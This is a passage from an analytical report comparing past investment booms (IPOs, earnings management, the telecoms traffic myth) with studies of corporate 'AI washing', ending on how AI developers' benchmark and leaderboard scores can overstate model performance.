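| Listed in 1999–2000 | 856 | −53.1% | −31.8 | −58.9 |
| Technology, without 1999–2000 | 2,689 | 42.3% | −5.1 | +15.1 |
| The same, loss-making, with sales over $100m | 417 | 41.2% | +11.1 | +15.7 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark, and for large companies the gap almost disappears. Anthropic, with very large sales and a recent operating loss, most resembles the companies in the last row, whose buyers did better than the market. But that row excludes 1999 and 2000, the height of the dot-com boom, which critics of the 2026 listings consider the relevant years. Also, no company in the table listed at a value anywhere near $1.5 trillion.

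Average returns also obscure large differences between companies. Of 8,883 companies that listed between 1975 and 2020, 59% lost money for an investor who bought at the first day's closing price and held for three years, and more than a third lost over half their value. Fewer than 2% returned more than 500%, and those few raise the average substantially.

Economists still argue about whether IPOs underperform the market, and Ritter (2003) called the finding contentious in a survey of the field. In *The Really Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, Gompers and Lerner (2001) studied companies that listed between 1935 and 1972. They found some underperformance when they compounded each share's return over the holding period, but none when they added up the differences from the market's return instead. When they analyzed returns by calendar date, IPOs earned as much as the market.

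Paul Schultz showed in *Pseudo Market Timing and the Long-Run Underperformance of IPOs* (2003) how new shares can trail the market on average even if nobody overpays. Suppose each year's new shares are equally likely to beat or trail the market by 10%. One firm lists in the first year. If its shares do well, four more firms list in the second year, and if they do badly, none do. Half the time, the only firm trails by 10%. A quarter of the time, all five firms beat the market by 10%. In the remaining quarter, one does well and four do badly, for an average of −6%. The expected average is therefore −4%, although every share was fairly priced when it was sold. Firms keep listing until a boom ends, so listings cluster just before the end. If buyers of SpaceX and Anthropic shares lose money, that alone won't show that anyone misled them.

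### Flattering accounts

Accounts are closer to what companies told investors. *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998) examined the accounts of about 1,650 companies for the year they went public. A company's profit differs from the cash it takes in because of adjustments called accruals. If it ships $10 million of goods on credit in December, it can count the sale at once, though the customer may not pay until March. Managers have some freedom in making these adjustments. For instance, they can record sales early or assume that nearly all customers will pay.

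Teoh and colleagues measured how short-term accruals moved with sales at other companies in the same industry, and used this to predict each newly listed company's accruals from its own sales growth. They attributed any accruals above the prediction to the managers' choices. They then followed the shares for three years, starting three to six months after the end of the financial year to give investors time to read the accounts. The 25% of companies with the most flattering accounts returned about 20 to 30 percentage points less than the 25% with the most cautious ones. Investors in Stein's model foresee the padding and allow for it, but these investors seem to have allowed for too little.

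Most of the padding was probably legal. Of 485 companies in the sample that listed between 1980 and 1985, only six appeared on a list of 159 firms caught breaking reporting rules in that period. Auditors had to check that accounts followed accepted principles, which is a weaker test than whether the accounts gave the most accurate picture. US prospectuses contained no profit forecasts because of the legal risk. Managers instead gave forecasts orally at meetings with investors, and analysts passed them on. This fits the prediction that companies shift their exaggeration to wherever liability is lowest.

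Whether managers meant to mislead is harder to establish, and Teoh and colleagues did not claim to have proved it. Optimistic managers might sincerely expect payment from customers who never pay. A companion paper, *Are Accruals during Initial Public Offerings Opportunistic?* (Teoh, Wong and Rao, 1998), found that high accruals in the year of the IPO were followed by poor earnings and negative accruals. Companies would show this pattern if they had reported profit early that belonged to future years. But a company would show a similar pattern if it spent its IPO money on inventory and customer credit, then later reduced both.

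Ray Ball and Lakshmanan Shivakumar made this objection in *Earnings Quality at Initial Public Offerings* (2008). They argued that such spending had badly inflated the earlier estimates, and found that British companies reported more cautiously when they went public, as one would expect if scrutiny restrains them. In *Abnormal Accruals in Newly Public Companies* (2016), Christopher Armstrong, George Foster and Daniel Taylor also attributed the pattern in US companies largely to ordinary business activity. These papers make the critics' case much weaker than the 1998 results alone would suggest.

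Some evidence does point to the need for money as a reason for aggressive accounting. In *Earnings management in Malaysian IPOs*, companies with aggressive accounts had worse returns than those with cautious accounts only if they had listed during the East Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. The results suggest that owners' own shortage of cash influenced decisions to list then. Companies may be under much less pressure to inflate their accounts in an ordinary IPO than in one whose owners badly need the money.

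### What borrowers report

Loan contracts often contain covenants, promises such as keeping profits above a certain multiple of the interest bill. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment or tougher terms. Mark DeFond and James Jiambalvo, in *Debt Covenant Violation and Manipulation of Accruals* (1994), studied 94 companies that had disclosed a breach. The companies' accruals were unusually high in the year before the breach, which suggests that managers had tried to keep reported profits above the required level.

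All 94 companies broke a covenant anyway, so the sample leaves out any company whose managers succeeded in avoiding a breach. Ilia Dichev and Douglas Skinner got around this problem in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (2002) by measuring how far borrowers were from their covenant limits. Unusually many borrowers narrowly met their covenants and unusually few narrowly missed them. Some may have met them by cutting costs or selling assets, but chance would not produce such a jump at the limit.

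Borrowers in deep trouble behave differently. In *Accounting Choice in Troubled Companies* (1994), Harry DeAngelo, Linda DeAngelo and Skinner studied 76 companies with persistent losses. The 29 whose covenants had forced them to cut dividends had similar accruals to the other 47. Most of the 76 were renegotiating with lenders, unions or the government, so they had a reason to look poor.

Borrowing thus seems to distort a company's reports mainly when the company is near a limit set in its loan contract, and mainly in the figure that the limit applies to. A company whose loans depend on its revenue or cash has a reason to inflate those figures, but it has no similar reason to exaggerate its technology unless the loans depend on that too.

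### Adding ".com" to the name

During the dot-com boom, some companies took internet-related names while changing little else. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took such names in 1998 and 1999. Rau's summary of the results in *Name Changes* says the shares gained about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, after accounting for market movements. The gains did not reverse during the study period. Companies with hardly any internet business gained about as much as real internet companies.

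A new name can be real news if it announces a new strategy, but that explanation would be more convincing if the gain had been larger for companies that had an internet business. Rau and other co-authors later found that, after the crash of 2000, companies that dropped ".com" from their names gained about 64% over sixty days. But managers choose when to change a name, and may do so when they have other good news coming. Companies that are already recovering may also be more likely to change their names, which would affect a sixty-day gain more than a ten-day one.

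Rau, Cooper and Huseyin Gulen found a similar effect on the money flowing into mutual funds that renamed themselves after a fashionable investment style. In the year before the change, these funds lost about 5% of their assets to unusual withdrawals. In the year after, they attracted about 30% in extra money, though they performed no better than before. For AI companies, this is evidence that a fashionable label can bring in capital even when customers could look up the facts, but it doesn't show how investors respond to detailed claims about a product.

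### "Internet traffic doubles every 100 days"

A central claim of the telecoms boom of the late 1990s was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would double 3.65 times a year, making it about 12.5 times (2^3.65) as high at the end of each year as at the start.

Internet traffic did grow about that fast for a short time. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimate in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic on the main US networks grew roughly a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, as the public discovered the web. Traffic then went back to roughly doubling each year. The table compares their estimates with the traffic the claim implies, starting from their 1996 figure.

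| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3.0 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Most network companies kept their traffic figures secret, so the estimates are rough, but they are good enough to show that by 2000 the claim was too high by a factor of at least a thousand. The traffic it implied, 37 million terabytes a month, comes to about 750,000 bits per second, day and night, for each of the 150 million Americans then online. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, most people connected through a modem that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used it for less than an hour a day.

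Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that a trade association later traced the claim to a February 1997 press release from the telecoms company WorldCom. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a report, crediting UUNET, WorldCom's internet business. The department had taken it from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET, according to a message by Odlyzko quoted in Coluccio's *Re* (2010). Within months, Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) pointed out that Inktomi's data ended in 1996. WorldCom's first statement may therefore have matched its evidence, but the claim became an overstatement as people kept repeating it.

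Odlyzko (2010), in *Re*, concluded that between 1997 and 2001 UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network. The press and public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked UUNET's John Sidgmore about traffic, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the mismatch.

Even the claim about capacity was hard to believe. O'Dell said capacity grew eightfold each year, and in 2001 UUNET boasted that it had enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth myths* that, at that rate, the company would have had about one mile of such line six years earlier.

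Companies that needed investors used the claim. Late in 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He presented this as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand in the next few years, which would have made Level 3 very profitable. People with less to gain also repeated the claim. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, put it in a book. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days, although the exchange's own website showed that doubling took about 230 days.

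### Why insiders kept quiet

In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time, and summarised their replies in a post headed *off-topic*. People who had joined late or worked at small firms tended to take the claim seriously, often because their own traffic had grown very rapidly. Experienced engineers at large firms were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but did not say so in public.

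One reason the claim went uncorrected closely matches Stein's model. Managers at the network company Genuity decided not to correct it because outsiders might suspect that Genuity was losing market share. When everyone expects a rate of 12.5, a company that honestly reports 2 or 3 appears to be doing badly.

Other reasons had little to do with investors. Some engineers didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Others found the claim useful when they asked their own managers for money. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year. Odlyzko persuaded the division's staff that it was only about doubling, which meant that AT&T, whose own traffic was growing fourfold, was gaining on its rivals. Many of the staff seemed disappointed, partly because saying that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get resources from head office.

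Scott Cleland, an analyst who advised large investors, judged the companies more harshly. In Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix*, he calls the claim "the trillion dollar fib" and argues that telecoms companies knew it was wildly inflated and that no company, bank or investor had an incentive to expose it. Odlyzko's account fits the record better because it also explains why people with nothing to sell believed the claim. It also suggests that a false claim can last even if few people lie. WorldCom did commit a huge accounting fraud, but mainly by misstating its costs.

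### What happened to the debt, the fibre and the technology

Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2002) reported that the belief led more than a dozen companies to build networks. Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre, so capacity grew much faster than the length of cable in the ground.

By June 2001, about 95% of fibre-optic lines lay idle, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million. The network companies replied that the glut was temporary, and that nobody should count fibre without equipment attached. Demand did keep growing, but many of the companies could not pay their debts in the meantime. Global Crossing, Teligent and WinStar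 went bankrupt. In October 2002 Michael Powell, then head of the US telecoms regulator, put the losses at nearly 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value in *Remarks of Michael K. Powell*. By some estimates the industry still owed nearly $1 trillion.

*Internet Traffic Growth* found after the crash that internet traffic was still growing at close to 100% a year, so the technology had not plateaued. Growth had slowed in 1997, before most of the construction, but the new rate was still extraordinary compared with any earlier communications service. Investors lost their money because they had paid prices that assumed growth of 1,150% a year.

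British investors had similarly rushed to buy shares in new railway companies in the 1840s. They usually paid a small deposit and promised the rest in instalments, so many were still paying for their shares after the price had collapsed. Between 1845 and 1850, railway shares lost more than half their value. But the trains worked, passenger numbers kept rising, and much of the network that the boom financed stayed in use for generations. Chakravorti (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the modern prospectus developed in response to the railway manias.

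### How far AI companies resemble these cases

Anyone who suspects a newly listed company of inflating its profits can compare its audited accounts with those of hundreds of similar firms. Even with this data, economists have argued for more than twenty years about how much of the apparent inflation is deliberate. Most claims about what an AI system can do are not audited, and researchers have no industry average to show how much exaggeration is normal. The IPO studies are therefore a reason to look for overstatement by AI companies, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

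Claims about released AI models are easier to check than the traffic claim was, because outsiders can try the models but could not measure UUNET's network. Claims about AI's trajectory are more like the traffic claim. That claim began with a real spurt in growth that lasted two years, and most people who repeated it never asked whether the spurt had ended. Only AI developers can see how their unreleased models are doing, and their engineers may have the same reasons to keep quiet that Genuity's managers had.

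Earlier technologies don't show how long a spurt of growth will last. Coffman and Odlyzko mention that the number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970. At that rate the country would have had 200 billion modems by 2000, but growth soon slowed to about half that rate. Mobile phone subscribers in the United States, by contrast, grew by about 50% a year for fifteen years, from 200,000 in 1985 to 97 million in 2000. A company that had promised this in 1985 would have sounded absurd. People seldom bring up mobile phones when they warn about AI, because booms that end in a crash are easier to remember. A fair comparison would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

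The financing also differs, since many telecoms companies had borrowed heavily, whereas Anthropic had far more cash than debt even before its IPO. But its compute commitments of $900.9 billion, which fall due over nearly two decades, are close to the entire telecoms industry's debt in 2002, before adjusting for inflation. If AI companies overbuild, less of the excess may be useful to later users than after the telecoms boom, because fibre could sit unused for years until traffic caught up, while AI chips become outdated much sooner.

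## What large studies of companies' talk about AI found

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, executives in many industries began to talk about AI. The number of sentences mentioning it on earnings calls, where managers present quarterly results to investors and analysts, rose more than fivefold, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?*. Regulators and economists suspected that some of this was AI washing, in which a company exaggerates how much it uses AI or how skilled it is with it. Because so many companies made similar claims within a few years, researchers can compare what hundreds of them said with what they then did.

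### Measuring talk and action

*AI Washing* (Boyuan Li, 2025) compares what managers at 721 US companies said about AI ("talk") with the AI staff those companies employed ("walk") from 2016 to mid-2024. The talk comes from the prepared remarks that open earnings calls, where managers have more freedom in what they say than in official filings.

The vocabulary of AI changes quickly, so Li trained a separate word model on each year's calls and picked the 100 terms closest in use to "AI". Li then gave ChatGPT the text around each term and asked it eight questions, such as whether the company was investing in AI and whether it was leaving the work to an outside supplier. Only passages about in-house work that required staff with AI skills counted. The score for a call is:

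talk = 100 × (mentions of AI terms, each weighted by its closeness to "AI") / (number of words)

Two mentions, each with a weight of 1, in a 4,000-word presentation give a score of 0.05. That is about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. At least three quarters of the calls score zero.

To measure companies' actual work on AI, Li used online résumés to count the employees whose job descriptions involve developing AI, then divided that count by the number of employees with job descriptions. The share averages 0.39%, but it is 0.04% or less in half of the observations.

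Li checked both measures against patents. A company with one standard deviation more AI staff filed roughly 28% more AI patents in the next quarter, while one that talked more about AI filed about 3% fewer. This is good evidence that the staff count reflects real development work, but weaker evidence that the talk was unfounded, because a retailer that uses AI to plan its shifts may have nothing to patent.

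Li left out the information and technology industries to concentrate on companies that use AI in their own business. Comparing AI talk with AI hiring would make little sense for frontier developers. Critics doubt OpenAI's claims about what its models can do and how fast they will improve, and a developer could exaggerate both while hiring thousands of AI specialists. For these companies, Li's study is useful mainly as evidence about whether investors reward AI talk they can't check and whether managers talk more when they have shares to sell.

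### Hiring after the talk

Companies that talk more about AI also tend to employ more AI staff later. But large, well-funded companies do more of both, so Li also compared each company with itself over time. Li found no increase in AI hiring in the two years after a company talked about AI more than usual, although there should have been one if the talk reflected real plans. For each standard deviation of talk in any one quarter, the estimates are consistent with at most about two extra AI jobs per 10,000 staff, compared with an average of 39. When Li counted only employees named as inventors on AI patents, companies that had talked more had slightly fewer of them later.

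Before 2019, companies that talked about AI did tend to hire AI specialists afterwards. The link may have weakened because more companies exaggerated, or because they could buy ready-made AI from suppliers and no longer needed their own specialists. Li tried to use ChatGPT to exclude talk about bought-in AI, but it could recognise such talk only when managers mentioned the supplier.

Another problem is that the 2025 version counted statements about current AI projects as talk, and a company may already have hired the people for those projects. In a newer version, presented as a conference poster, Li ran a fairer test by counting plans instead, and again found that talk did not predict hiring.

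The newer version also identifies 246 cases in which a company talked about its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. These cases were concentrated in manufacturing and were more likely at smaller companies. Some of the companies may have exaggerated, while others may have dropped a sincere plan or retrained existing staff. The count stops in mid-2022 because each case needs two years of follow-up, so it excludes everything companies said after ChatGPT appeared.

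Yang Cao, Miao Liu, Jiaping Qiu and Ran Zhao reached a more favourable view of what companies say about AI. Their study of US annual reports from 2010 to 2023, summarised in *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), found that companies with more AI-skilled staff were more likely to mention AI. Companies that mentioned it later invested more and grew faster in sales and employment.

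This conflicts with Li's results less than it seems to. Li also found that companies that talk more about AI tend to have more AI staff, and the link disappeared only when Li compared each company with itself over time. The studies also used different documents, and managers may be more careful in an annual report, where exaggeration carries more legal risk.

### What investors reward

In Li's newer version, each additional standard deviation of talk about AI was associated with a share-price gain of about 0.2% over the three days around the call, after subtracting the market's return. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $20 million. If the company sold new shares amounting to a tenth of itself at that price, its existing owners would gain about $2 million. That is a small reward, but mentioning AI two more times takes almost no effort.

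Within a year, the gain had turned into a loss of 1.9%. For AI staff, by contrast, the share price hardly moved at first but was 9.3% higher after twelve months for each standard deviation of AI staff. A standard deviation is about 1.2% of the workforce, three times the average company's AI staff, so few companies make a change that large. Companies that expect to do well may also hire more specialists, so the hiring may not have caused the higher price.

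These long-run figures have changed a lot between versions. In 2025, Li estimated the gain from AI staff at about 25% over 360 days. More talk about AI was followed by a gain of about 1.4% over the same period at companies that went on to employ AI staff, and a loss of about 1.2% at those that employed none. The immediate gain from talk has changed less between versions, and was about 0.25% in the earlier one.

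*Speculation in the Age of AI*, which ranks companies by the gap between their AI talk and their AI efforts, also found that investors overvalued companies with a large gap, in this case for about three quarters. Investors thus seem to discount AI talk less than Stein's model assumes, much as buyers of newly listed companies discounted flattering accounts too little.

Specialist investors were less easily swayed by talk about AI. Li identified 98 fund portfolios that invest in AI companies. More of these funds held a company's shares when it had talked more about AI, but not if the company then employed no AI staff for the next four quarters. The funds could not have known about the later staffing, so they presumably had other ways of judging the company. Frontier developers also get much of their money from large professional investors, but these investors would find a claim about an unreleased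 model much harder to check than the number of engineers at a manufacturer.

### Slides and contradictions

Wen and Guo did a similar study of about 2,300 Chinese listed companies between 2018 and mid-2025, with more than 45,000 quarterly observations. They also left out information technology companies and found that talk about AI did not predict later investment.

Their measure of talk includes pictures, because a company can write cautiously in its reports and exaggerate on its slides. They gave charts and the text beside them to Qwen-VL, an AI model that can interpret images. If a chart contained something specific that matched the text, such as accuracy figures, the model gave an exaggeration score near 0. If a generic picture stood beside grand claims, the score was near 1. Wen and Guo then calculated:

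risk of AI washing = density of AI terms × (1 + exaggeration)

Pictures can therefore at most double a company's score. A company that backs every claim with data but writes about AI twice as densely scores the same as one whose pictures are only decorative. The measure is still largely a count of AI terms, so a company can score high because it has a lot of AI to write about. Companies may also choose generic pictures to keep their designs from rivals. Qwen-VL's scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of 500 documents (rank correlation 0.81), but a picture can match the text even if the AI doesn't work.

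The measure of action also has weaknesses. It combines the types of patents a company receives, the growth of software and data assets in its accounts, and the share of its payroll that goes to technical research staff. A drug company with many chemists could score high on much of this measure without using any AI.

Wen and Guo flagged a company as AI washing if its risk score was in the top 30% of its industry that quarter and its investment over the next year was in the bottom half. They flagged 12.4% of observations. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations (half of 30%) would meet both conditions by chance, so the 12.4% depends mostly on where Wen and Guo set the thresholds and doesn't measure the proportion of companies that exaggerate. It may even mean that companies that talked heavily about AI invested slightly more than others, although recent quarters without a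 full year of follow-up could also have lowered the count.

Checking particular claims for contradictions with the evidence is more promising. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, built a system that does this with reports, images and videos. One manufacturer wrote that AI detected defects on all 12 of its production lines with 99.7% accuracy. Its video showed a person checking parts that the AI had flagged, and the company had no recent AI patents or AI job advertisements. Wen and Guo's system gave the company a very high risk score. But a company might have people recheck the output of an accurate AI system, and might have bought that system from a supplier.

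Wen and Guo also examined 400 of the system's errors. In 41% of the false alarms, a young AI company had made ambitious claims that Wen and Guo judged to be well-intentioned. A method that flags ambitious claims as deceptive would be particularly unreliable for frontier developers, which talk mostly about things they have not built yet.

### More passages about AI, and a smaller share about using it

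Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, studied about 33,000 official filings by companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan used a language model to sort them by whether they described AI in actual use. The model missed almost half of the passages that did, and Karasan corrected the totals using 1,000 passages that a person had checked.

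The table shows the number of passages per 100 filings, with the last three rows worked out from the shares Karasan reports.

| Kind of passage | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages about AI | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3-fold |
| AI in actual use | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
| Plans | 2.1 | 11.1 | about 5-fold |
| Trials | 0.2 | 0 | — |
| General or unclear | 19.5 | 149.4 | about 8-fold |

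The share of passages about actual use of AI fell from 26% to 13%. Karasan calls this dilution, because companies reported more use than before but their other text about AI grew faster. In what Karasan calls displacement, reports of use would themselves have become rarer, as one might expect if companies were talking about AI instead of using it.

Dilution can happen without anyone exaggerating. Suppose a bank truthfully describes one use of AI in 2021 and adds three passages about AI-related risks, such as fraud and new regulation. In 2025 it truthfully describes three uses and adds twenty passages about risks. The share of passages about actual use has fallen from 25% to 13%, though the bank uses AI more. Companies have a legal reason to add such warnings, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company failed to mention.

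The kind of text companies added also fits poorly with a wave of false promises. Plans made up about 7% of the passages in the earlier period and 6% in the later one, so the extra text was overwhelmingly general. In 2023 companies wrote about 60% more passages about AI than in 2022, while reports of use stayed flat. Reports of use then nearly tripled in 2024 and rose by more than half in 2025. Companies would produce this pattern if they discussed a new technology first and then adopted it.

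These findings do not show that the companies were honest. Karasan did not check whether the AI systems existed, so a false report that a company uses AI counts as actual use. Companies are also unlikely to make their boldest claims in official filings. Karasan's totals combine the large AI companies in the S&P 500, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, with hundreds of others.

### Companies that say less than they do

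A company may also play down its AI so that rivals don't copy it or hurry to catch up. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls this AI hushing and tests whether pressure from rivals leads companies to exaggerate or keep quiet.

Ju sorted competing companies into ten groups twice, first by how much they said about their past AI investments and then by their share of AI-skilled staff. A company's score is its talk group minus its staff group, so a company in the ninth group for talk and the fourth for staff scores +5, which counts as washing. The reverse scores −5, which counts as hushing. Ju counted only statements about past investments, so a company can't count as washing just because it announces plans.

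A ranking can't show how common exaggeration is. If every company in an industry doubled its claims, the ranks, and therefore the scores, would stay the same. If one company exaggerates and moves up, an honest competitor moves down and may appear to be hushing. Still, the scores have some connection with outside evidence. Investors' lawsuits over AI washing mostly involved companies with high scores, and the shares of the strongest washers later did worse than those of the strongest hushers.

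Ju measured pressure by comparing the research spending of a company's rivals with its own. Companies under more pressure hired more AI staff and talked more about AI, but their talk grew more than their hiring. One standard deviation of extra pressure widened the gap between talk and hiring by 0.8 of a group.

A company's own circumstances might affect both how much its rivals spend relative to it and how it talks about AI, so Ju also used changes in tax credits. When a US state makes its research tax credits more generous, companies there spend more on research, which puts pressure on competitors in other states without making the competitors' own research cheaper. This outside pressure also led to washing. According to a later abstract of *Caught up in the AI rat race*, the effect disappears where companies have strong reasons for secrecy.

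Competition is therefore a serious alternative to financing as an explanation for exaggeration, and these studies provide better causal evidence for it. The two are hard to separate completely because, according to the later abstract, companies that exaggerated under pressure also attracted more capital. These companies ended up less efficient than those that reported their AI investment accurately, and slightly less innovative in AI.

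### Whether the need for money explains it

None of these studies isolates the effect of financing. To do that, researchers would need something that changed a company's need for money without affecting its AI business, such as a large loan that happened to fall due during a credit squeeze. Li comes closest by looking at seasoned equity offerings, in which a listed company sells new shares.

On earnings calls in the week before such a sale, companies talked about AI much more than usual but had not increased their AI staff. Their share prices also rose about seven times as much in response to this talk as at other times. If the usual gain is 0.2%, that would be about 1.4%, or $140 million for a company worth $10 billion. Owners selling a tenth of the company would gain about $14 million, a stronger temptation than the usual $2 million.

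This is what the critics' argument predicts, but there are other explanations. A company about to raise money has to tell investors what the money is for, and that may be AI. Hiring a team takes longer than a week, so one would have to check whether the company hired one over the next two years. Companies also tend to sell shares when they have good news, and other news on the same call could explain part of the price gain. Li's poster doesn't give the number of share sales behind the result or the result's margin of error. It would also help to know whether managers talked more about other subjects that appeal to investors before a sale.

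Wen and Guo found that the gap between talk about AI and investment in it was wider among companies short of finance. This is only a correlation. They classified companies with an index based on size and age, so "short of finance" in practice means small and young. Such companies may talk about AI before they can afford to invest in it, or their founders may be more optimistic than the managers of older companies.

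Ju, by contrast, found that pressure from rivals led to more exaggeration among companies that could raise money from shareholders cheaply and whose shares were easy to trade. In the simple model of exaggeration, a company may inflate its claims because it has many shares to sell (a high s) or because investors believe what it says (a high λ). Both findings fit this model, but almost any pattern would, so they support it only weakly. Anyone applying them to AI developers would also have to decide whether OpenAI in 2025 counted as short of money, because its bills were so large, or well supplied, because investors were so eager.

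Managers' pay provides somewhat better evidence. Li measured how many dollars a chief executive gains when the share price rises by 1%, and compared the fifth of companies where this figure was highest with the fifth where it was lowest. The two groups had similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more in the high-incentive group, while hiring hardly differed between the groups. The increase in talk became clear two quarters after the release.

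ChatGPT's release was an outside event that affected all of these companies at once, which rules out many other explanations. But the companies had not set executives' pay at random. Chief executives with the largest shareholdings often founded the company or run a very large one, and either could make them quicker to discuss a new technology. Li controlled for company size and industry trends, but could not control for personality.

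The measure also captures how much stock an executive owns, while Stein's model depends on how much the executive intends to sell soon. A founder who plans to keep every share for ten years gains little from a three-day rise in the share price. Even if the result is correct, it concerns executives' own wealth, which can tempt them to exaggerate even if their company never needs to raise more money.

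Lenders may also reward AI talk, though in theory they have less reason to. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, estimated how much each Chinese listed company would be expected to write about AI given its AI patents, and counted anything beyond that as AI washing. Companies that did more of it used to borrow more cheaply than others. After the Chinese government made AI a national priority in its 2021 five-year plan, their borrowing costs rose by at least 0.125 percentage points relative to other companies', or at least $1.25 million a year on $1 billion of debt.

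Xu and colleagues think the plan prompted lenders to examine AI claims more closely. But the gap would also have narrowed if lenders had offered better terms to companies with many AI patents because the government now favoured those companies. The cheap loans before 2021 may also have another explanation. Xu and colleagues found that washers were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies, and a lender might reasonably consider a subsidised company safer, whether or not it believed the company's claims about AI.

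## How developers' claims compare with independent tests

Frontier developers publish test scores, and outsiders can often run the same tests, so these developers' claims are easier to check than a manufacturer's remarks about its use of AI. But a developer and an outside tester can report very different scores for the same model without either saying anything false. Readers need to know how each score was produced before they can treat the gap as overstatement.

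### How an accurate score can mislead

Developers decide which tests appear in an announcement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so readers couldn't use them to compare rival models. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks of its own. These choices are consistent with Milgrom's account of a seller who has many facts to choose from and reports the best ones. Some of the variety is harmless, since developers sell different products and have to replace tests that have become too easy.

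Known faults don't seem to make a test less popular. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues counted came after that report.

Scores also depend on how the tester marks the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives the example of a 50-question test in which a model has to identify the group behind a cyberattack. One model named exactly the right group 22 times, for a score of 44%. If closely related groups also count as correct, the same answers score 70%. The test's creators released both marking rules without saying which to use.

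A developer's choice of test can also make its progress look smaller than it was, as OpenAI's did with its o3 model. OpenAI's safety report on o3 used a version of a virology test that asks for one correct answer per question, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. SecureBio, the non-profit organisation that created the test, later asked both models to pick out every correct answer, which is harder, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version no longer measured improvement.

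Developers can also raise a score by spending more on computing power. A model may work on each problem for longer, or answer it many times and submit the most common answer. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. The score was real, but few customers would pay that much for the same performance.

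The number of attempts matters even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem in a test, and its attempts are independent. A developer that counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right can report a score of 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). That score is useful to a customer who can quickly tell which answer is right, but for anyone else the model is right 30% of the time.

Test questions may also leak into a model's training text, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which GPT-4 filled in hidden answers from MMLU, a popular exam-style test, 57% of the time, far more often than chance. This can happen without the developer intending it, because developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many tests.

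*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developer copied some or all of its rivals' scores from other reports. The developer ran every model under the same conditions in only eight. If a developer tunes the test conditions to suit its own model but copies its rivals' scores, part of the model's lead may come from the tuning.

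### Publishing the best of several scores

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, and one 17 points ahead about 52%.

A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Suppose a developer enters five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points (the standard error). The copies might score 1187, 1195, 1201, 1205 and 1212. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the model appears 12 points better than it is, although every vote was genuine.

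Developers normally enter variants that differ slightly, so the top-scoring variant is usually better as well as luckier. The table shows the average effect of choosing it. The last three columns assume that the variants' true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain from luck | Different variants: total gain | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
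| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
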